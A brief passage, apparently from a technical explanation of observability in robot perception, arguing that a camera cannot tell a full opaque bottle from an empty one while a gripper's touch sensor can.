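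If c is exactly zero, no history of latent states helps. A full opaque bottle and an empty one standing on a table look the same however long the camera records them. The gripper's touch sensor could distinguish them because it responded to something the camera could not detect.
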